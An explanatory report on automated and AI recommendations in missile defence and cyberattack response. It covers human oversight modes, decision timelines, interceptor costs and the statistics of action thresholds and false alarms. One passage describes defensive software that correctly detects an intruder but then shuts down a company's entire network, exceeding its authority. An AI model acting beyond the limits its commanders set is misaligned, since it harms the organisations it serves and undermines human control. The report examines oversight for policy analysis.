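# AI recommendations made in seconds for missile defence and cyberattack response: reliability, alignment and human oversight

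## What does the AI recommend, and what can a person still change?

Missile defence and cyber defence both depend on software that turns large amounts of data into advice about what to do next. In missile defence, the software combines radar and satellite measurements to work out what is flying, where it is heading and which interceptor could reach it. In cyber defence, it looks for signs of an intruder on computers and in accounts, and works out how to cut the intruder off. A recommendation is an action the software proposes, such as firing at a target or isolating a computer, which is then accepted or rejected by a person or under a written rule. The decision may have to be made in minutes or seconds, and some systems act without waiting for one.

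The U.S. Army fielded its Patriot air-defence system in 1984 with an automatic mode that can fire without an operator's consent. The scale of such automation has changed since then. The United States is now planning Golden Dome, a shield of sensors and interceptors over the whole country. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's managers devoted the first large tests to command-and-control software and to new links between sensors and weapons. Companies can also buy security software that disconnects machines on its own. The subject here is defensive interception and response inside one's own networks, not nuclear retaliation or attacks on anyone else's computers.

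### One missile

The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops these defences, divides the interception of a ballistic missile into ten steps, from detection to checking whether the interceptor hit. Satellites detect the launch first, by its bright, hot exhaust, and send a rough position to radars. Fixed rules can handle most of this stage by counting a signal as a detection if it stays above a set strength for long enough.

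The radars then begin a track, which is the defence system's record of one detected object's position, speed and presumed identity. Tracking software predicts where the object should be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next radar return and corrects its estimate. The statistics are well understood, but the task gets harder when objects fly close together and the software has to work out which return belongs to which track. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave this difficulty as one reason for seeking new AI tools.

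The software must next classify the objects it detects. Once a missile's engines burn out, the warhead usually separates and travels on among launch debris and perhaps decoys. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this group of objects the threat cloud, and the software has to pick out the warhead from it. It can use fixed rules, which compare speed, height and flight path with a list of known threats, or a trained classifier, which has learned from labelled examples which measurements go with which kind of object. Fixed rules have a poor record with ambiguous cases. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, including on the Army's inquiry into why its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to defend against a nuclear salvo at the edge of space.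 Hawley found the borrowed rules "brittle" in Patriot, which works lower down, in cluttered air where mistaken identity is much more likely. A trained classifier may cope better with ambiguous cases, but only to the extent that its training examples included them.

Somebody then has to judge the threat. Software can calculate where the object will land and whether anything worth defending is there. People add information the sensors cannot supply, such as when a friendly aircraft is due back. They also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire.

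Assigning interceptors, unlike labelling a track, is an optimisation problem. For each incoming missile, the software multiplies the value of what the missile threatens by the chance that every interceptor sent against it fails. It then adds up the results and searches for the assignment with the smallest total. Suppose two missiles threaten equally valuable places. Interceptor A has an 80% chance of hitting missile 1 and a 70% chance of hitting missile 2, while interceptor B has a 70% chance of hitting missile 1 and a 20% chance of hitting missile 2. Sending A at missile 1, its better target, leaves B with missile 2, and on average one missile gets through (0.2 + 0.8). Swapping the targets cuts the average to 0.6 (0.3 + 0.3). An operator who looked only at A's assignment might well switch A back to missile 1 and make the defence worse. So a person can sensibly reject a label after looking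 at one track, but can hardly revise an assignment without seeing the rest of the plan.

*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) argues that interceptors in orbit would face the same problem against hundreds of launches, too many for a person to have time to decide on each shot.

In the Missile Defense Agency's account, the human decision comes just before launch. The fire-control software computes an intercept and a launch time, and the launch command goes out if the crew judges the threat credible. After launch, operators can still send the interceptor a new path, and Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight. After the intercept, sensors in several places check whether the threat is gone, and the software should already have a plan for another shot.

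Language models are suited to textual evidence, such as the classified intelligence reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants its new tool to combine with radar and video. They have no obvious role in the radar calculations.

### One intruder

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment on a laptop. The laptop's monitoring program raises an alert, either because a fixed rule matches the file to a known threat or because a trained classifier scores the laptop's behaviour as abnormal. Large organisations get far more alerts than their analysts can read, so software groups related alerts into incidents and lists the urgent incidents first.

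The next stage is investigation, which an alert can start automatically in Microsoft's Defender products. The automated investigation checks files, running programs and system settings on the affected machine and labels each item malicious, suspicious or no threats found. Much of the evidence at this stage is text (logs, scripts, emails), which suits language models. They can summarise an incident for an analyst and suggest what to do next, and some can also run the commands.

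Containment means any action that limits the intruder, such as isolating the laptop, blocking a web domain or disabling the employee's account. Fixed rules commonly determine which action follows each verdict. The system usually has no optimiser, since blocking one domain does not use up the means to block another. A mistaken action disrupts the organisation's own work.

The last step is restoration, which includes cleaning or rebuilding the machine, resetting passwords and reconnecting the machine. People do much of this with scripts, which can undo what the defence software has done. Microsoft warns customers about routines that regularly check that every current employee has a working account. Such a routine could switch an account back on during the attack, just after the defence software had switched it off.

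A security team can reverse far more of its actions than a missile crew can. If a suspected threat turns out to be harmless, analysts can undo the action on one device or across the whole organisation, though they cannot restore the hours a hospital's computer was offline. A missile crew cannot undo an interceptor's strike on a friendly aircraft. This difference matters when people decide how much evidence to require before acting.

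### Label, ranking, proposal, action

"The AI recommended it" can refer to quite different outputs.

| Output | Missile defence | Cyber response | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | This track is a ballistic missile | This file is malicious | Everything: no action follows yet |
| Ranking | Tracks in order of danger | Incidents in order of urgency | The order, and how far down to look |
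| Proposed action | Fire interceptor 4 at track 12 | Isolate this laptop | Approve, refuse or amend |
| Action unless someone vetoes it | Launch follows unless the crew halts it | The laptop goes offline unless an analyst stops it | Stop it in time, or reverse it if possible |

After seeing a label, a person still has to decide what to do. An analyst may agree that a file is malicious and still leave the laptop connected for ten minutes to learn where the intruder goes. A ranking gives only an order, so the top item may be harmless, and on a busy night an attack may be too far down the list for anyone to see it. Engineers can also feed one output into another. *Methods and systems for threat engagement management*, a patent by Lew, Chan and colleagues (2013), describes a system that ranks targets by how lethal they look beside decoys, then feeds the list to a module that matches interceptors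 to targets. An error in the ranking therefore reaches the crew as part of a finished plan.

The same output can also play a different role without any change to the AI. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for alerts with a confidence score, ideally within two seconds of the data's arrival and at most within five. It wants them to serve an analyst who decides, a person who supervises, or a fully automated process. An alert that is only a label to the analyst becomes an action if it is connected to a rule that launches an interceptor or isolates a computer above a certain score. A level of accuracy that is good enough for the first use may be far too low for the second, so a claim that a system "is 95% accurate" means little unless the reader knows how the output will be used.

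### What happens if nobody answers?

A system is usually said to have a human in the loop if it acts only after a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself unless a person stops it. Patriot can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

American policy uses different terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted, before the latest revision, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves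 while an operator can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with "in the loop" and the operator-supervised one with "on the loop". The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the targets. An operator can therefore be fully "in the loop" and see only what the software has put forward. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

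Knowing what the system does when nobody responds is more informative than either vocabulary. The operator may be busy with another track, the message may arrive late, or the person may hesitate. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system then holds fire, and a real missile may get through. In automatic mode it launches, possibly at a friendly aircraft. The less time a crew has, the more cases this default decides. If the crew can examine only 20 of 100 tracks, the default decides the other 80, whatever the manual calls the mode.

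The name of a setting can mislead, as Microsoft's "Semi" automation level shows. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) described "Semi" as requiring approval for any remediation. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* defines semi-automation more loosely, with some actions running automatically and others waiting for approval. But for attack disruption, a feature that contains attacks in progress, "Semi" permits action with no manual approval, according to the company's settings page. An administrator who chose "Semi" to keep a person in the loop would therefore not get that protection for this feature. To prevent automatic action on a group of machines, a customer has to choose "no automated response".

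The 2021 post announced that customers who had opted into preview features would move from "Semi" to "Full", under which the software approves its own actions immediately and people can only undo them afterwards. Microsoft argued that threats spread while actions await approval, and reported that organisations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels. This is decent evidence that waiting does harm, but weaker evidence for the switch as a whole, because the organisations chose their own settings and the figure does not show how often full automation removed something harmless.

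Golden Dome's managers want the default level of human control to change with the threat. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as the threat accelerates. Both writers support the programme, but they object that this does not settle who changes the level of automation, or what happens once an adversary has learned what triggers a change.

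### What the system has to get right

A false alarm is treating something harmless or friendly as an attack, as when a battery fires at a returning friendly jet. A miss is treating a real attack as harmless, or failing to act on it in time. In one miss, in January 2024, an enemy drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the enemy drone killed three American soldiers.

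The action threshold is the probability of attack above which the system recommends or takes an action. With a threshold of 90%, the system recommends firing on a track scored at 95% but not on one scored at 85%. The system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 180 of 200 alerts marked 90% should be real attacks. If only 120 are, a commander who chose the threshold to accept one false alarm in ten at that score is getting four in ten.

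People who rely on such a system can reasonably demand three things. Its answers must be right often enough and arrive in time to be useful, its stated confidence must match how often it is right, and it must pursue its commander's purpose within the authority it has. An accurate system can still fail the third demand. For example, software that correctly detects an intruder and then shuts down the company's entire network stops the attack but causes the disruption the attacker intended. How far such authority should extend is openly disputed, including between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

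The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Major General Frank Lozano, who was running the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News in 2025 how engineers might build this in. They would first write down what each human operator does and which data drive each decision, then code algorithms to make those decisions. At set points, the software would have to report that it lacks the authority to decide and pass the matter back to a person. That person still needs enough time to decide, and the engineers have to specify what the system does if no answer comes.

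## How many seconds are there, and is there time for a person?

Missile crews and security teams both work against a deadline, and most of the time before it goes on things other than deciding. A person gets whatever remains:

time to decide = last moment at which a response still works − sensing − computing and communication − the interceptor's flight (or the delay before containment takes effect)

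The table applies this sum to five cases. An asterisk marks a round number assumed for illustration.

| Attack | Response must arrive by | Sensing, computing, communication | Flight or containment delay | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel intercontinental missile, hit from orbit while its engines burn | 175 s | 45 s | 100–130 s | 0–30 s |
| Intercontinental missile's warhead, hit in space | 29 min | 10 min | 10 min* | 9 min |
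| Shorter-range missile, hit near its target | 42 s after radar contact* | 10 s* | 16 s* | 16 s |
| Network intrusion at the average speed | 29 min | 5 min* | 1 min* | 23 min |
| Fastest network intrusion on record | 27 s | 5 min* | 1 min* | None |

### While the engines burn

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, during what is called the boost phase. The missile is a good target then because its exhaust is bright and it has not yet released decoys, but it is hard to reach in time. For launch sites deep inside Russia or China, only interceptors in orbit could be close enough.

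In *Space-based Missile Defense*, the physicist David Wright (2026) calculates the time available to intercept a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. Satellites cannot reliably see the missile for the first 30 seconds. Software then needs about 15 seconds to estimate where an interceptor could meet it. The interceptor has to hit at least 5 seconds before the engines stop, or the warhead will already be fast enough to reach its target. That leaves about 130 seconds for both deciding whether to fire and the interceptor's flight.

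Frederick Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, also puts the earliest possible shot at about 45 seconds. He adds that the defence would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), produced by a study group that Lamb chaired, describes using such time to rule out a spoof or another kind of missile, check that the defence is working, and refine the estimated trajectory.

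Much of this time is spent waiting for evidence, and a faster computer would not shorten the wait. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 km in height and range, which reveals little about where it is going. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, which confirms whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. The contractor Booz Allen appeared to argue in 2025 that AI tracking would let its proposed interceptors fire very early. Wright thinks this is unlikely to work well, even if it is possible, because the defence would waste scarce interceptors on missiles that threatened nobody and each interceptor would need extra fuel to correct its course.

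### The price of a second

Lamb estimates that the United States would need 4,000 orbiting interceptors to defend against one solid-fuel missile, and 40,000 against ten, with only 30 seconds for assessment. The 2025 report gives slightly lower figures, 3,600 and 36,000, perhaps because it leaves out Alaska and some northern cities. The report's figures fall to 1,600 and 16,000 if the interceptors fire almost automatically instead of allowing 30 seconds for assessment.

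Waiting longer to fire means the defence needs more interceptors, because each one can protect only the area it can reach before the missile's engines stop. In the 2025 report, an interceptor accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km per second and must hit the missile within 165 seconds of the missile's launch. An interceptor fired 45 seconds after that launch has 120 seconds to fly and can reach about 400 km. One fired at 75 seconds can reach about 280 km. Area depends on the square of the radius, so the later interceptor covers about half as much ground, and the defence needs about twice as many to leave no gaps. The American Physical Society's fuller model gives 2.25 times as many.

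The number of interceptors needed rises faster the longer the decision takes. By the same rough calculation, taking a full minute to decide would require about six times as many interceptors as deciding immediately.

The satellites also keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Ten missiles launched together from one place need ten interceptors within reach at once, so the total number in orbit must be ten times as large as for one missile. If the launches were at least 200 seconds apart, new interceptors would move into range between them, but an attacker has no reason to space them out.

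At the report's prices, an interceptor and its supporting satellite cost roughly $19 million to $32 million to build and launch. Giving a person 30 seconds to decide when ten missiles are launched would take 20,000 extra interceptors, at a cost of about $380 billion to $650 billion, or well over $10 billion a second. Launch prices have fallen steeply since those estimates, and according to the report the total could fall by a factor of ten or more. With a tenfold fall, each second would still cost more than $1 billion. The estimates also favour the defence, since they assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures.

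Engineers could instead keep the number of interceptors fixed and make each one faster. In one arrangement of 2,000 satellites that Wright examined, allowing 30 seconds to decide leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight instead of 130, which raises the mass of each satellite from 855 kg to 2,490 kg. The mass grows so quickly because a faster rocket needs more fuel, plus extra fuel to push that fuel.

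Allowing time for a human decision requires far fewer extra interceptors against a liquid-fuel missile. North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for nearly five minutes. The defence could fire 65 seconds after launch and hit the missile as late as 285 seconds after launch, so a 30-second decision would use only a small part of the available time. Allowing those 30 seconds raises the number of interceptors needed from 400 to 500 against one missile, and from 4,000 to 5,500 against ten. A government that could afford the automatic system could probably also afford the extra interceptors needed to include a person in the decision.

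At the opposite extreme, U.S. Defense Department studies have found it possible to build a missile whose engines burn out in under a minute. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds would have almost no time to fly, so removing the person from the decision would not make this defence work.

### In space

In the midcourse phase, after the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timetable of warnings for a 30-minute flight. Satellites detect the launch after 1 minute, warning teams give a first judgement of the threat after 4, and radars confirm the attack after 10. The timetable concerns a president's decision about retaliation, but the sensors would give a missile-defence crew the same warnings.

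The warhead re-enters the atmosphere during the last minute of its flight, so an interceptor in space has to hit it by about minute 29. If the interceptor flies for 10 minutes, it must launch by minute 19. The crew then has 15 minutes after the first judgement, or 9 minutes after the radar confirmation, which is ample time for a person to decide when there is only one missile.

If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 54 seconds for each. If every warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, there are 100 objects to examine and about 5 seconds for each. Even ten more minutes with the same data might not help the crew, because a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead where there is no air to slow it. Wright calls telling them apart an unsolved problem after decades of work.

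An attacker can also shorten the flight. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile fired at Washington from Russia's nearest base would take about 30 minutes on a normal path and 21 on a lower one. If sensing and the interceptor's flight take as long as before, losing those 9 minutes uses up the crew's entire margin.

### Near the target

Batteries such as Patriot intercept missiles as they come down near the place being defended. Suppose a radar detects a missile 100 km away, approaching at 2 km per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. The interceptor averages 1 km per second and has to meet the missile 16 km out, which the missile reaches after 42 seconds. The interceptor needs 16 of those seconds to fly there, and tracking and classification take another 10, so the crew has 16 seconds left to decide whether to fire.

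That is long enough to press a button, and perhaps to notice something plainly wrong, but not to investigate. One advantage for the crew at this stage is that the upper atmosphere strips away the decoys, as Michael Griffin, a former head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, pointed out in a public discussion (transcript in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, 2025). But the crew still has to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

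The crew may also get a warning before the 16 seconds begin. A ballistic missile with a range of 600 km flies for about six minutes. If satellites report the launch within the first minute, the crew has about four minutes before radar contact to check whether any friendly aircraft are due and to decide what it will fire at.

### Inside a network

Cyber defenders usually measure how fast an attack moves by its breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported that criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells fast automated response, and its figures cover only the intrusions it saw, so other organisations may face a different mix of attacks. The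 company gave no median and did not report how many intrusions were fast or slow.

That omission matters to anyone deciding how many analysts to hire, because the average alone doesn't show how often a team will be in time. Suppose a team needs 20 minutes to find and contain an intruder. If nine intrusions in ten break out after 32 minutes and the tenth after 2, the average is 29 minutes and the team is in time for nine. The average is also 29 minutes if nine break out after 5 minutes and the tenth after 245, but then the team is in time for only one.

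Alerts also queue. If three arrive at once and an analyst spends 10 minutes on each, the third will be finished after half an hour, too late for an intrusion of average speed. More analysts would help, but a week has 168 hours, so staffing even one position around the clock takes more than four full-time people.

The 27-second record leaves too little time for any number of analysts to reliably open an alert, understand it and act, so stopping such an intrusion before it spreads requires software that acts alone. But this is a single case, which does not show how often intrusions move that fast and cannot justify automating every response.

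Breakout is also an imperfect deadline. An intruder who has reached a second computer may still need hours to find anything valuable, so a response after breakout can prevent most of the damage. But CrowdStrike describes one intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

### The case for removing the person

At the same 2025 discussion, Lisa Porter, a former deputy to Griffin at the Pentagon, argued that such timelines meant Golden Dome would need "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", with no person in or on the loop.

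She was describing an attack by a major power. Many missiles would come from widely separated places, and many interceptors would depend on sensors elsewhere. The enemy would use decoys and false data, and would jam navigation and communications, so commanders at a central post might not be able to see the whole battle or reach every battery. Software in many places would have to share data and choose targets, and she wanted engineers to format the data for other machines, whether or not people could understand it. She accepted that a defence with 20 minutes for each missile would have plenty of time for a person, but she objected that planners can no longer assume an attack of one or two missiles.

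Her most striking number concerns hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at great speed within the atmosphere. Against one of these, she said, an interceptor has less than about seven seconds between its last update from outside sensors and the moment its own sensor must find the target. Those seconds come after launch, so they don't measure how long the crew had before firing. They are evidence that the interceptor has to steer itself at the end, which hardly anyone disputes.

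Her argument about the number of objects and broken communication links is better. A crew with 5 seconds for each object is not really deciding anything, and a battery that must ask permission over a jammed link will hold fire. But the false data she expects would also mislead the software, and nobody would be watching for its mistakes. Lamb draws the opposite conclusion from the short timelines, citing the greater risk of firing by mistake as a reason against the space-based system.

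Griffin, a leading supporter of missile defence, agreed with Porter about command and control but called shooting at boosters from space "basically a fool's errand". He put the chance that a given booster would come within reach of a reasonably sized fleet at under 1%. He therefore doubts that the defence that most clearly leaves no time for a person is worth building.

Some contractors want a smaller change. Defense One (2025) reported that Wald, a manager at Booz Allen, wanted software to recommend intercepts while people supervised, which would cut the crew from a dozen to two. This would keep a person on the loop, but each person would have six times as much to watch.

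### Buying time back

Detecting the missile earlier is the most direct way to gain time. In bad weather, satellites may not detect a missile until it has climbed above the clouds, at about 7 km. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, report estimates that a radar on an aircraft could detect it 10 to 15 seconds sooner. They also simulated interceptors launched from aircraft against a North Korean missile, and found that cutting the delay before firing from 75 seconds to 50 or 30 increased the protection of North America. However, the radar has to fly within about 650 to 1,000 km of the launch, which is practical near North Korea but hardly practical for the interior of China. Detecting the missile sooner also doesn't make its destination clear any earlier. The benefit is clearer near the target. In the Patriot-like example, doubling the radar's range from 100 km to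 200 km increases the crew's time from 16 seconds to 66.

With several layers of defence, a commander who has poor evidence during the boost phase can hold fire and leave the missile to interceptors that meet it in space or near its target. Interception is then harder if there are decoys. The American Physical Society concluded that no existing system has proved effective against a realistic intercontinental attack, so the next layer may be a poor one to rely on. Layers help more against shorter-range missiles, where the lower defences have a clear view of their targets.

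A crew could also fire at once and keep assessing, with the option of aborting the interceptor in flight, as Patriot crews can. In the boost-phase case, this would move the decision from 45 seconds to some point in the following two minutes, when the evidence is much better. It could save a rocket carrying a satellite, but the interceptor would still be lost because it cannot return to its orbit. An attacker could therefore still use cheap decoy rockets to use up the interceptors in that part of the sky. The interceptor also carries on unless the abort message reaches it, and Porter's scenario assumes that the enemy will attack the communication links.

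Temporary measures give a person the most time, because the person can decide after the software has acted. A security system could isolate a suspicious laptop within seconds and reconnect it after 20 minutes unless an analyst confirmed the threat. That could stop even a 27-second breakout, provided the software detected the intruder quickly enough, and a mistake would disconnect one employee for 20 minutes. The same rule would be reckless for a computer that runs hospital equipment. Warnings can work similarly in missile defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that in Israel a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no human involved, under rules that officials wrote in advance and tested against thousands of real launches. A false siren sends people to shelters unnecessarily, which is far less harmful than shooting down an airliner.

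Porter is right that people have no time to decide in the final seconds of any interceptor's flight, or when solid-fuel missiles must be intercepted from orbit, where a delay of even 30 seconds more than doubles the number of interceptors needed. She is also right that nobody can approve each shot in a large raid. But people do have time to decide against one or a few warheads in space, against slow-burning missiles if the government will pay for the extra interceptors, and in most cyber intrusions that take the average time. Even in a large raid, a commander with several minutes' warning can make the decisions that apply to the whole attack, such as which cities to protect first and how many interceptors to keep back, and let the software assign the shots.

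## How much accuracy does a faster decision cost?

Defenders who are short of time can act sooner on weaker evidence, but they will make more mistakes. How many mistakes they should accept depends on how much harm each kind does.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that a track or an alert is a real attack. If the defenders act, they may be acting against something harmless, at a cost of C_false. The average cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C_false. If they hold back, they may let an attack through, at a cost of C_miss, so the average cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges into a formula for the action threshold:

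act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for acting depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the threshold is a 1/21 probability of attack, or about 4.8%. Of 100 tracks that just reach it, about 95 are harmless. Acting against all 100 is still justified, because letting the five or so real attacks through would do about as much damage as the 95 mistakes.

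If a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95.2%. Defenders should then hold back when the probability of an attack is 90%, even though an attack is by far the most likely explanation. The same software should therefore act at 5% in one place and wait at 90% in another, so somebody has to decide how harmful each mistake would be before the threshold can be set.

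The formula assumes that acting always stops the attack. If an interceptor hits half the time, firing prevents only half the expected damage, and the 4.8% threshold rises to 9.1%. The formula also assumes that p is accurate, although software can report a probability that is badly wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to p because p also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one event in 100,000 is a real attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events, it will raise about 100 false alarms and almost always catch the one real attack, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

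Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how the rarity of attacks affects the reliability of alarms in network defence. His example is a small organisation whose computers log a million records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an attack. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would have to flag no more than 0.001% of harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 0.1% of them, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

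Catching a larger share of attacks hardly makes alarms more reliable. At the lower false-alarm rate, if a detector catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, 58% of its alarms are still correct. A buyer comparing two products should therefore care more about their false-alarm rates than about whether they catch 95% or 99% of attacks. Axelsson's inputs were assumptions about a network of his day, but the arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers log more harmless activity without a matching rise in attacks.

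An alarm that is right 1% of the time falls short of the 4.8% threshold that applies when a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. Defenders should act on it only if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful. That may well be true when the response is to isolate a laptop for 20 minutes, because 100 mistaken isolations would take up about 33 hours of work, and stopping one serious intrusion could easily be worth that. An equally unreliable alarm would not justify shooting at aircraft, because defenders would fire on about 100 harmless ones to stop one missile.

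The base rate can also change suddenly. If a war begins and one event in 100 is now an attack, alarms from the same detector are right 91% of the time. The base rate also depends on what the detector has to identify. In July 2025 the U.S. Space Force reported that its missile-warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Launches are therefore fairly common among the hot spots that satellites detect. But none of those launches was an intercontinental attack on the United States, so the base rate is far lower for software that has to identify such an attack.

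*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes the resulting dilemma for security teams. Responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting before responding. Waiting helps if more evidence arrives in the meantime, and statisticians have worked out precisely how much evidence is enough.

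### What another look buys

During the Second World War, the U.S. Navy told a captain named Schuyler to use a statistical test that fixed the number of observations in advance. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, he suspected that better procedures existed. A test of fixed length continues even when the early results are decisive. The statistician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave a method for deciding after each observation whether to stop.

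The method keeps a running evidence ratio, which is the probability of the observations so far if the object is an attack, divided by their probability if it is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. If a radar look finds a speed that 60% of missiles have but only 20% of aircraft, the software multiplies the ratio by 3. It then compares the ratio with two limits. It classifies the object as an attack if the ratio is at or above the upper limit, and as harmless if the ratio is at or below the lower limit. Otherwise, it takes another look.

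The designers calculate both limits from the error rates they are willing to accept:

upper limit = (1 − miss limit) / false-alarm limit

lower limit = miss limit / (1 − false-alarm limit)

If false alarms are limited to 0.1% and misses to 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.001, or 990, and the lower threshold is about 0.01.

Suppose each look at a missile multiplies the ratio by 3 and takes 2 seconds. Six looks give 729, which is not enough, and seven give 2,187, so the software needs 14 seconds to declare an attack. If the crew has to decide after four looks, the ratio is only 81. The lecture notes *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test* show that the chance of a harmless object ever pushing the ratio above a given number is at most one divided by that number. Firing at 81 therefore guarantees only that the software will fire at no more than about 1.2% of harmless objects, compared with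 the 0.1% the designers wanted. Each look the crew gives up saves 2 seconds and triples the maximum share of harmless objects that the software could fire at.

The last column of the table shows the probability of attack if one track in 1,000 was an attack to begin with.

| Looks | Seconds | Evidence ratio | False-alarm limit | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 11% | 0.9% |
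| 4 | 8 | 81 | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 12 | 729 | 0.14% | 42% |
| 7 | 14 | 2,187 | 0.05% | 69% |
| 10 | 20 | 59,049 | 0.002% | 98% |

After four looks, odds of 1 to 999 become 81 to 999, a 7.5% chance that the track is a threat. After seven looks, when the test has met its strict false-alarm limit, the track still has a nearly one-in-three chance of being harmless.

How long a crew should wait before firing depends on which mistake is worse. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the crew should fire after four looks, when the probability that the target is a threat is 7.5%, above the 4.8% threshold. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 95.2%, and passing it takes ten looks, or 12 seconds longer. In the earlier Patriot-like example, 26 seconds passed between radar contact and the last moment to fire. Both crews could fire in time, but the one that waited for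 ten looks would have only 6 seconds left for everything else.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* reports that a fixed-length test needs two to three times as many. But real observations do not all multiply the ratio by 3, and some lower it. If an object fits neither description well, such as a friendly drone on an odd course, the ratio can stay between the limits for longer than a fixed-length test would have taken.

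A missile may arrive before the test finishes, so the designers also need a rule for when time runs out. Firing on the evidence available means more false alarms, while holding fire means more missed threats. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, found a similar trade-off between accuracy and time in AI advice to doctors treating injured children.

### When the looks repeat the same mistake

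Multiplying the probabilities from successive radar looks is correct only if the looks are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the next. Radar looks taken two seconds apart at the same object are rarely independent.

Suppose a friendly jet dives steeply, and a steep dive is three times as common among missiles as among aircraft. The radar sees the dive in all seven looks. If the software treats the looks as independent, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 3 seven times, a factor of 2,187, and reports a 69% probability of attack. But the dive is one piece of evidence, so the odds should be multiplied by 3 only once, which gives a probability of 0.3%.

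The correct method is to work out how much each look adds, given the looks before it. If every look after the first multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, seven looks give a ratio of about 34. Reaching 990 then takes 16 looks, or 32 seconds, which is longer than the battery has. Software that wrongly assumes independence will seem to reach a decision in less than half that time, so it will score well on a test that measures only speed. A faster radar that takes the same look twice as often would not help much. A different kind of sensor or a reply from the aircraft would help more, because its errors are less likely to match the radar's.

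### What the mistakes cost

The action threshold needs a figure for each mistake, and some of the costs are easy to overlook.

On a computer network, the harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the software switches off. Disconnecting a hospital's whole network can leave doctors without records and test results, and suddenly stopping a factory can spoil a batch or damage machinery. If disconnecting the hospital's network would hurt patients as much as the attack itself, a false alarm is as harmful as a missed attack, so the software should act only when an attack is at least 50% likely. The hospital could sensibly let its software isolate an office laptop at 5% and still require 50% before it disconnects the whole network.

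False alarms can also cause operators to miss real attacks later. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and judged that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had yet tested this on intrusion detection, so he was extrapolating. If he was right, the harm from a false alarm includes a higher chance that the operator will ignore the next real attack.

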